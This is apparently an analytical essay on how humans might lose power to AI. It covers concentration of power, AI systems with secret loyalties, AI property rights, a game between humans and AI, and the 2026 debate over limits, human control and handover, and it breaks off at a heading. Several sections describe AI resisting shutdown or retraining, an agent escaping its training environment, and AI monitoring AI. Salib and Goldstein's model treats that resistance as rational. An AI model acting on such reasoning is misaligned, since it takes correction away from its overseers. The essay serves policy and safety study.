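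The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument in an online exchange with some of the paper's authors. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, he argued. If they had AI that served them faithfully, they would ask it how a new way of running their company or government would affect them, and reject any that would remove them from power. They wouldn't need to cooperate with each other, because self-interest would be enough. They also wouldn't need to slow their AI down, since it could compete as hard as any other AI and defer to them only about how to use what it gained.

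A defender of the paper replied with a model of two teams, each made up of humans and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but requires that its humans stay in charge. The defender expects the first team to win, with no humans in control of it.

Greenblatt thinks the second team's condition would put it at almost no disadvantage if alignment were solved. Otherwise the team might have to pause to make its AI safe, but perhaps only once. In his example, the team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead. If it pauses for a month to work on safety, it is still ahead in a third of cases. If that work has a 50% chance of success, the team has a one in six chance of winning with AI it can trust, compared with one in two if it had not needed to pause.

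The disagreement is largely about whether keeping humans in charge would set a group back once or slow its growth permanently. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and grow at the same rate, but one loses 5% of its resources at the start by keeping humans in charge. A century later, it still has 49% of their combined resources. If keeping humans in charge instead slows its growth to 10% a year while the other grows by 12%, its share falls to about 14% after a century. The paper's defender expects a permanent slowdown, because people would have to keep checking that their AI was trustworthy, and doing this well would take a lot of resources even if the AI was trustworthy.

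One of the paper's authors instead argued that AI will mostly serve organisations, not individuals. Firms and states tend to preserve themselves, and on this view they are much less aligned with people than they seem. A prime minister spends a lot of time doing what the state requires, and may believe she wants to. An AI adviser might tell a citizen that she is losing power but decline to help her reform the government, because the adviser's overseers answer to that government.

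Powerful people can lose power by competing with each other. In 1914 the emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia went to war partly to protect their countries' standing, and by the end of 1918 all three dynasties had lost their thrones, though to other humans. For all humans to lose power, the organisations would have to keep running against the wishes of every owner and official. Obedient AI would make that harder, because at least some of those people could order it to stop.

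Greenblatt therefore seems to have the better argument about whether any humans would stay in charge, provided alignment is solved. That argument is much less reassuring for people who have no shares or office to protect, and Greenblatt himself said the typical person shouldn't take comfort in it.

### Ruling with fewer people

Every ruler so far has needed helpers, who can refuse orders. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants watching a population of 16 million. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had thousands of armed men ready, but local officials let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. With AI to read the messages, watch the cameras and control the weapons, the leadership would have needed very few helpers, and local officials might not have been able to let the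 march go ahead.

Large projects have also depended on persuading many people that the project is at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar of Forethought for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. With enough computing power, a small group could use copies of an AI system to do the work instead.

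Rulers also have to give their supporters money and concessions. An article on Venezuela and Cuba in Fortune (2026) argues that dictators can ignore weak elites but have to accommodate strong ones, often by repressing outsiders who might challenge them. Suppose a ruler needs 200,000 officers and officials and has to pay each of them an extra $30,000 a year to stay loyal, for a total of $6 billion. If AI reduces the number needed to 2,000, the ruler can pay each of them an extra $1 million a year and still save $4 billion. Those who remain would gain a lot from the change, which helps explain why insiders might go along with it.

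A small group would still have to get control of the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law, or a few people might keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. AI systems could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so an army could buy AI that passed all its tests but was loyal to someone else. Hadshar's profile adds that these systems might pass their loyalties on to the systems they help to build.

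### How likely is rule by a few?

Torges (2026) estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

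More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Torges gives a probability of 2–10% to one of the two largest routes, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. The autocracy might steal the design of leading systems, sabotage its rivals, or adopt AI faster in its government and armed forces. The main obstacles are that autocracies are behind in most respects and that democracies would respond, for example with export controls or cyberattacks. Torges thinks autocracies' chances improve if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because they tend to save more and face fewer regulatory barriers when building up industry.

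The other large route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The company would presumably contribute the AI, and the politician the legal authority and the army. Torges also considers a deal among the leaders of the most powerful states. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it.

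These figures are mostly personal judgement. Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model that also takes gut estimates as inputs, and added the midpoints of the ranges to get a total. The estimates for almost every route also depend on a guess that there is a 70% chance some country could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest. If that chance were 35%, the total would fall to roughly 12%.

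The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of solving alignment if it came, would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 9%. The remaining 77% includes rule by a few hundred people, so it is not the chance that ordinary people keep their power. Torges also leaves out cases in which power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it.

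The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because other people can check the reasons behind it. Governments have soldiers and can raid a company's offices, but companies can't do the same to governments.

### Elections that no longer decide much

Hadshar is particularly concerned about cases that might never look like a seizure of power. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she said she didn't expect a country like the United States to take the vote away from its citizens. In the future she described, elections continue, but parties use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI is biased towards candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters are getting richer and are fairly content. Meanwhile a small group decides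 on foreign policy and investment, and influences what everyone else believes.

An invented scenario in Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours shows how a check on power could fail without any change in the law. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the American government's tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power used for AI in the United States. A government council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, but the council's AI comes from one of the merging companies and has been subtly favouring it. The president has the legal power to stop the merger but no independent way to check the forecast, and drops the idea.

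Rich people and companies already influence which candidates run and what voters hear. Hadshar expects AI to make this much worse because it would weaken several protections at once. People would have no work to withhold, AI would do much of the work of journalists, judges and civil servants, and events might move too fast for institutions that developed at human speed.

She acknowledges that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, and would therefore have good reason to prevent it. She answers that they might not notice in time, might be distracted by a war or mass unemployment, or might be getting too rich from their investments to object. The last reason seems the most convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to be fooled.

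AI could also make politicians easier to hold to account. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. This would help against the biased advisers Hadshar describes if people could choose AI from companies with no stake in the matter. However, catching a politician in a lie matters only if voters can remove that politician and the replacement actually makes the decisions.

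### What changes in Tivy's argument

If humans can lose power gradually like this, Tivy's argument doesn't require a rebellion. AI would only have to be cheaper than humans at one job after another for the losses to begin, even if it hadn't surpassed them in organised general intelligence as a whole. People could give up a good deal of control before anyone knew whether AI could run a country.

But gradual disempowerment doesn't establish Tivy's conclusion that machines will replace humans. If AI obeys its owners, a few dozen people could have the material advantage that his first premise requires, and their position would be secure. For machines to replace them, either their AI would have to stop obeying them, or they would have to compete until they all lost power, as the three dynasties did in the First World War, but with no other humans to take over.

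Nearly everyone else would be powerless in any of these cases, but some cases might be worse for them than others. Tivy expects extinction because automated factories would not need clean air, but human owners would still have to breathe.

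## Whether law, property and trade could protect a weaker humanity

Human owners would be safe in such a world only while their AI obeyed them. If it stopped, they would have title deeds and contracts but nobody to enforce them. Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) imagines the same situation with humans as the stronger side. They live among a species that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel its resentment. Hume thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures could own nothing, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

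Hume reasoned that people follow property rules for what they get in return. A farmer leaves his neighbour's field alone so that the neighbour will leave his alone. He has no such reason to follow the rule with creatures that could never threaten his field.

Hume argued that people would owe kindness, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them. His own examples suggest that both are harder to predict. He wrote that Europeans' superiority tempted them to see Native Americans as such creatures, and that they then abandoned kindness as well as justice. He also wrote that men together had enough force to keep women from owning anything, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. A weak group may therefore get more than kindness if the strong do not act together.

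### Law that AI systems would need among themselves

If there were many powerful AI systems and they could harm each other, they would want property rules for their own sake, and those rules might protect humans too. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should aim for this. Most of his students instead wanted future robots to be weak and stupid, while experts at a workshop thought it most important that robots have the right values. Hanson compared humans among vastly more capable robots to retirees with few skills to offer. Someone choosing a country to retire to wants low prices, people she likes and little risk of robbery, and doesn't look for stupid neighbours or study their answers to a values survey. He argued that humans could prosper if robots kept the peace with them through the same law that robots used among themselves.

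In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future run by computer copies of human brains, Hanson argued that the copies would have a reason not to rob humans, because both would rely on the same legal and financial institutions. Guive Assadi extends the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). An AI system has a reason not to help rob humans for being obsolete, he argues, because a newer model will make it obsolete too, and the precedent could then be used to take its own property.

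AI systems' fear of setting a precedent for robbery would protect humans much better if humans owned a small share of the world's wealth than if they owned a large one. Suppose ten AI systems each own 9% of the wealth and humans own the other 10%. If the AI systems rob humans and split the proceeds equally, each goes from 9% to 10%. They lose on average if the precedent adds more than a 10% chance that each will later lose everything. But if humans own half of the wealth and each AI system owns 5%, robbing humans would double each system's wealth, and the added chance would have to exceed 50% for them to lose on average. Humans will own nearly everything at first, so they would have to rely on other strengths until their share had shrunk.

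A reader of Hanson's post asked why people who could build law-abiding robots would not also give them other good values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* similarly objects that an AI system that wants to please you would be far better than one that merely trades with you. Both are right about what would be best, but Hanson's proposal might still work if training went wrong, because AI systems that cared nothing for humans could want their own property to be secure.

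A more serious problem is that AI systems could keep the legal system but exclude humans from it. Assadi acknowledges in *The case for AI property rights* that his argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule. He lists three obvious alternatives: property for a single superintelligence, property only for those with superhuman ability to coordinate, and property only for AI. A single AI that had surpassed all of civilisation would have no use for the existing economy, and no other agents would be left to learn from what it did.

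History gives some support to this worry. American settlers confidently bought, sold and mortgaged farms while their government was taking land from Native nations. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations could sell their land only to the government, not to private buyers. Settlers did not conclude that their own deeds were in danger, because the rule was clearly aimed at Native nations. A rule against humans would be just as clearly targeted, so AIs might not see it as a threat to their own property.

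Assadi's point about obsolescence is a good reply. An AI system cannot be sure it will always be useful, so it has reason to fear a rule that protects only the useful. It would have less to fear from a rule that protected machines but not humans, or if it could upgrade itself instead of being replaced. Human conspirators also have trouble trusting each other to stop after the first victim, but AI systems that could inspect each other's code might be able to trust each other.

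### A game in which peace pays

Hanson's argument concerns AI systems that might not need humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an earlier stage, when AI can threaten humans but could still lose a great deal by fighting them. They describe a game between humans and an AI whose aims partly conflict. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means permanently stopping the other from pursuing its aims. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

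| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace is worth 6,000 in total and war only 2,000, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1,000 rather than nothing if it attacks, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people towards this outcome. AI systems are property, and a company whose system shares 40% of its aims will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system has a reason to resist, and the police would take the company's side.

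Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. With such a right, humans would still make the AI work for them but would give it part of the 5,000 by treating it better. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. With only 3,999 to divide, no split would satisfy both. Humans would also lose something every day by honoring the right, so the AI would expect them to take it back.

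Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. No court could enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, but the two sides could make ordinary bargains. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own aims. If each side gains 3 units of value from every bargain and could gain 5,000 from a surprise attack, then after 1,667 bargains each has gained more from trade than it could have from attacking.

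The game then has two stable outcomes, in which both sides trade or both attack, depending on what each expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, while AI is still weak and humans could simply take its work. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that humans mean to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Hindus and Muslims could remain useful to each other, and neither group was about to surpass the other in everything.

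The arithmetic is also more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting and say that including it would only mean more rounds of trade. In fact it can mean that no number of rounds is enough. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, this means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year, which is plausible. With one bargain a year, it means less than 0.06% a year. So the result depends on whether trade is large compared with what a winner could seize.

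The model also ends when one side wins, but an AI that won and could run mines and factories by itself would keep getting richer, using everything it had taken. It would lose only what humans had been adding through trade, and it would gain the land and energy they had been using.

Salib and Goldstein accept that giving an AI rights would not restrain it if it could defeat humans with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They think AI could become far more capable than humans before reaching that point, partly because humans could destroy what it wanted. They suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were losing a conflict with AI, which would hurt AI much more than people. They would also forbid AI systems to improve themselves without oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and would not let them copy themselves freely. Without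 such limits, an AI might use its earnings to become strong enough to stop trading.

Even if these protections worked, people might not keep political power. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts but no vote, because a country that taxed them to ruin would lose their business. They use this to argue that AI systems might not need political rights. But if AI systems ran the government, humans could be the ones who had secure contracts but couldn't vote.

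### What an hour of human work would be worth

The game assumes that humans will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the idea that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant anyway, because the half hour she saves is worth $500.

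An AI system can copy itself, so it will not be short of time as a person is, but it might be short of chips. Suppose an hour of chip time can produce research worth $40 or do an hour's bookkeeping. If nobody can make more chips, a firm could hire a human bookkeeper to free an hour of chip time for research, and it would pay her up to $40 an hour. If AI got better at research, she could earn more, even though she had not improved.

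Now suppose anyone can make and run more chips for $0.50 per hour of use. A firm that needs another hour of bookkeeping can buy another hour of chip time without taking any away from research, so no employer will pay a person more than $0.50 for that hour. A human bookkeeper may still have a comparative advantage and find work at $0.40 an hour, but a ten-hour day would earn her only $4. Comparative advantage implies that trade at some price would benefit both sides, but that price may be too low for her to live on.

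Automation might make many goods so cheap that $4 buys a lot. Food might not become as cheap, because growing it takes land and energy that machines could also use. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Farmers would still have used horses at some price, but that price no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

Human wages therefore depend on whether something AI needs stays scarce, and whether people need it too. A lasting shortage of chips would be good for wages, since people don't need chips to survive. An energy shortage would be bad for wages, and Salib and Goldstein concede that AI might then have reason to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy problem, for example with fusion. But firms also have good reason to expand the supply of chips, so wages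 could be high during the years it takes to build chip factories and collapse afterwards.

Human work would then be a poor guarantee of peace. Suppose four billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, and AI saves $0.10 an hour by hiring them at $0.40. AI would save $800 billion a year, less than 1% of what the world produces today. In a much larger machine economy, the land under people's farms and cities could easily be worth more than that. People might keep an advantage in a few jobs, such as delicate handwork. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI trained on human writing might like having people do certain things, but people's safety would then depend on AI's tastes.

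### Owning without being able to defend it

People whose work is worth little could live on what they own, as Hanson's retirees do. Debate over how well this would work picked up after *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, examined in December 2025 how full automation would affect inequality. Trammell and Patel argue that machines used to need workers, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. As the rich bought more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. Robots that can do all the work would stay useful however many there were, they argue, so owners of capital, who have historically received 20–40% of income in rich countries, would eventually receive nearly all of it.

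Most people own very little that would benefit from full automation. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Poorer households with assets mostly own homes, which don't contribute to making robots. American incomes have a Gini coefficient of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push that to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect the rich to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep growing unless governments around the world taxed capital heavily.

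Others have disputed parts of this argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found that it conflated several questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* discusses a rival forecast in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, so inequality stays at today's level instead of growing. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* questions whether today's capital owners would remain the wealthiest. During the industrial revolution, factory owners started with much less wealth than landowners but soon overtook them because factories earned higher returns than land. If AI creates new kinds of capital, the first owners of that capital could overtake everyone who holds the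 old kinds.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave their main assumptions unstated. The most important one here is that property law still binds those strong enough to ignore it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* stresses that capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. Whoever controls the machines and guards at those sites could ignore the shareholders. A reader commenting on *On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 post, thought a company head could take everything by buying off only a few people, provided the AI cooperated.

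Humans could lose their property without anyone breaking the law. A flat might be worth $20,000 a year to the family living in it and $2 million a year to a firm that wanted to fill it with servers. A tax on the full rental value of the land would force the family to sell. A wealth tax that took two percentage points a year more than the family's savings earned would halve those savings in about 35 years. Hanson's protection would not cover these taxes because they apply to everyone equally, so a server firm that voted for the land tax would not be setting a precedent that threatened its own property.

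In one fictional scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), people befriend their robots and come to see owning them as slavery. Robots gain legal rights, take paid jobs and stand for office, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People protest but are outvoted, and most starve. The story moves implausibly fast, with robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030, but it shows why Salib and Goldstein are right to treat owning property and making copies as separate rights.

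Humans could defend their property against such taxes if they kept control of the government, but their political power would then need some protection other than property. A reader commenting on Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* doubts that there are many examples of groups that lost all their economic power and kept their political power. Britain's peers stayed rich after losing most of their political power, but the people who governed after them also owned houses and savings.

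### Two broken treaties

Treaties between colonial governments and indigenous peoples are the closest historical test, because the balance of strength shifted greatly toward the governments after the treaties were signed. In 1867, when fighting the Kiowa and Comanche on the southern plains was still expensive, the United States signed a treaty that reserved land for them and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign any agreement giving it up. By 1875 hunters had killed most of the bison and the last free Comanche bands had surrendered.

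In 1892 government negotiators produced an agreement to open the reservation to settlers. Fewer than three-quarters of the men had signed, and many said that interpreters had misled them. Congress approved a version of it anyway in 1900. A Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued the secretary of the interior, Ethan Hitchcock, but settlers had already moved in by the time the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903. The Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation, and that it would not examine Congress's motives. Anyone who felt wronged would have to ask Congress for help, and the Kiowa had no voting representative there.

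This is very close to what Tivy's first two premises predict. The courts were working normally, and the same judges protected the settlers' new farms. The decision still stands. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the Muscogee reservation still existed, but only because Congress had never clearly abolished it. The court repeated that Congress can break its promises to tribes.

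The Treaty of Waitangi also failed at first to protect Māori land and authority. When Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed it in 1840, New Zealand had about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans. The Māori text promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands, although in the English text they gave up sovereignty. Settlers kept arriving, and after wars in the 1860s the government confiscated more than a million hectares. In 1877 the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity". By 1896 the Māori population had fallen to about 42,000.

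But in 1975, parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and ten years later it let the tribunal investigate breaches dating back to 1840. In 1987 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring state land without protecting Māori claims to it. The government has since negotiated settlements with many tribes. In 1995 the Waikato-Tainui tribes received a formal apology and NZ$170 million in land and money, although the confiscated land was worth far more by then. In April 2025 parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, after tens of thousands of people marched against it.

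Māori were still much weaker than the state in 1975, so the revival of the Treaty of Waitangi counts against Tivy's view that people keep a position only as long as they could defend it by force. But the revival did not restore what the treaty had promised. Māori got compensation and more influence, but parliament kept the final decision and in 2004 blocked Māori claims to the foreshore.

Several things made the revival possible. Māori men had been able to vote since 1867 in four reserved seats, which the Labour Party relied on. A Māori cabinet minister, Matiu Rata, brought in the 1975 law. The Māori population had recovered to about 270,000, and many had moved to the cities, where they worked, studied law and married into settler families. In the month the law passed, thousands of Māori completed a march of about 1,000 kilometres to parliament. Many other New Zealanders had come to feel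 that the confiscations were wrong, and the state could afford to pay.

AI systems could easily afford to support humans, since a small share of a vast economy might keep everyone comfortable. They would also have excellent records of what they or their makers had promised. If humans kept the vote in a parliament that AI systems obeyed, they could bargain there as Māori did, but then they would not have lost political power. Humans could not intermarry with AI systems, and protest marches would achieve little if nobody who saw them could feel shame.

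The remaining protection is conscience. New Zealanders inherited ideas about promises and fairness that their great-grandparents had ignored, and could apply them later, when doing so required less sacrifice. AI systems trained on human writing might have inherited such ideas too, and a written agreement would give them something definite to honour if they ever acted on those ideas. But Māori had to wait more than a century after the confiscations for this to happen. They could wait because enough of them still had land and food, but people who had lost their farmland and power supply to machines might not survive the first winter.

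## Limits, human control and handover in the debate of 2026

No society yet depends on AI systems to act ethically, and people could decide never to let that happen. By December 2026, AI companies and their critics were arguing about three options: limiting how capable AI becomes, building superintelligence while keeping people in charge of it, and handover. Handover, the most controversial option, is a deliberate transfer of some or all final decisions about society to AI systems.

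These plans depart from Tivy's argument at different points. A limit would prevent premise 6 from coming true, because AI would never become practically superior to humans. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge of superintelligence has to reject premise 3, which treats AI guards as mercenaries. Supporters of handover can accept all six premises, because they expect superintelligent AI to treat people well by choice. They only have to reject Tivy's suspicion that nobody can build such a system.

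### Stopping or limiting AI

Tivy ended his 2023 essay with a choice between stopping AGI and letting it replace humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, also wants governments to prevent superintelligence, but for a different reason. In *The Problem*, written for the institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods. Their argument leaves open the possibility that better methods might one day make it safe. Tivy's first premise is more pessimistic, because it implies that people would be insecure beside any superintelligence, even a kind one.

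On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman made a milder proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for building smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on shared limits and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of humanity's future, and that every leading company should promise the same.

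To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

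Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and companies could all measure it on the same secret text. But it is a poor measure of the capabilities in premises 5 and 6. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, so the scale has no obvious point at which AI overtakes humans. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, though they could do far more together. Better software around GPT-6 Astra greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 but would not have changed its perplexity. Altman and Brockman also suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters for keeping power.

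They do not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on their post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a little harsh. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. The company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a company can pause only so many times if its rivals don't. According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company will hold back further scaling if it has to but cannot do the job alone. He thinks enforcement needs international coordination.

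Promises alone would probably not last. If six companies each had a 95% chance of keeping to the limit in any one year, the chance that all six would keep to it for ten years would be about 5%. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Limits on nuclear weapons, which do have inspectors, have worked better. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and a single failure could matter much more with superintelligence.

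Inspection would also get harder over time. If the computing needed to build a forbidden system halved every year, a project that takes a million chips today would take about a thousand in ten years. Inspectors could hardly miss a million chips, which need as much electricity as a large city, but a thousand would fit in an ordinary office building.

Still, a great advantage of a limit is that the people enforcing it would only have to deal with other people, whom they could inspect, bargain with and punish. They would not need a promise from anything stronger than themselves. They could also lift the limit whenever they liked, whereas superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

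OpenAI's version would lose this advantage if the limits loosened until AI far surpassed people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. But their company also reserves the right to change its mind, and a company's principles are easier to revise than a law. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about such changes and says it can imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment, although maximising human empowerment was its core belief in the November post.

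### Building superintelligence and staying in charge

Altman rejected handover repeatedly that autumn. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. In early November he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should constrain AI progress, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. He also opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding.

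That last remark resembles an idea of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, quoted this passage in a report for the news site Axios about views inside Anthropic. Her evidence came from several kinds of source:

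| Statement | Who made it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around | Amodei, November 2024 | Research teams |
| "we really want to turn it over" to AI | Amodei, February 2026 | Decisions on which lives depend |
| In "many cases" humans will want to stay in charge | Amodei | Decisions that humans might make worse than AI |
| "utopia ruled by god in a box" | An Anthropic slide, several years old | The company's vision of a better world |
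| Humanity should surrender some decision-making power | Unnamed sources | A view they called common inside Anthropic |

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also distinguished governing a society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

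Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he does support handover. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, and this seems right. None of Amodei's remarks in the table endorses government by AI. His remark about AI giving orders sounds much worse without its context, which The Straits Times omits in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Some of Anthropic's employees may well favour handover, as Mills's sources told her, but this does not show what Amodei believes.

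A better objection is that automating tasks can itself lead to handover. Amodei's distinction works well for driving, because a city that lets AI drive its taxis can still close a street to them. But the imagined democracy that automated its civil service also handed over only tasks, and its voters ended up unable to reverse the changes.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, as a special case. He wrote that "we may want limits" on it and that it would not be safe for Anthropic's Claude to do it fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be. The Straits Times reports that, in the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. A company could approach fully autonomous AI development this way without deciding to. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems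 for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated, which would at least give officials some warning.

Supporters of human control also need a way to keep it once AI is more capable than people. Mowshowitz describes a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak in which people use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the plan will fail on the current path because AI capabilities are growing too fast.

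An invented example shows why the speed of AI progress matters. Suppose AI's ability to do harm doubles every five months, while the harm that monitors can contain doubles every eight. If monitors start with a fourfold lead, they lose it in about 27 months. If AI's ability to do harm also doubled every eight months, they would keep the lead indefinitely. Barak's plan therefore depends on slowing AI progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak has no good method for choosing or enforcing a speed limit.

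If it worked, this course would change people's political rights the least. They could still vote for a government that wanted less AI, and AI that was willing to serve them would add to their power. But voters have had little say in whether to take the risk. In *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI statement, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever argued that people around the world should decide the limits on AI democratically, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman and Brockman's November post again leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Amodei has published a five-part plan for AI legislation. A legislature is at least an existing mechanism, but American lawmakers cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries.

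### Handing over on purpose

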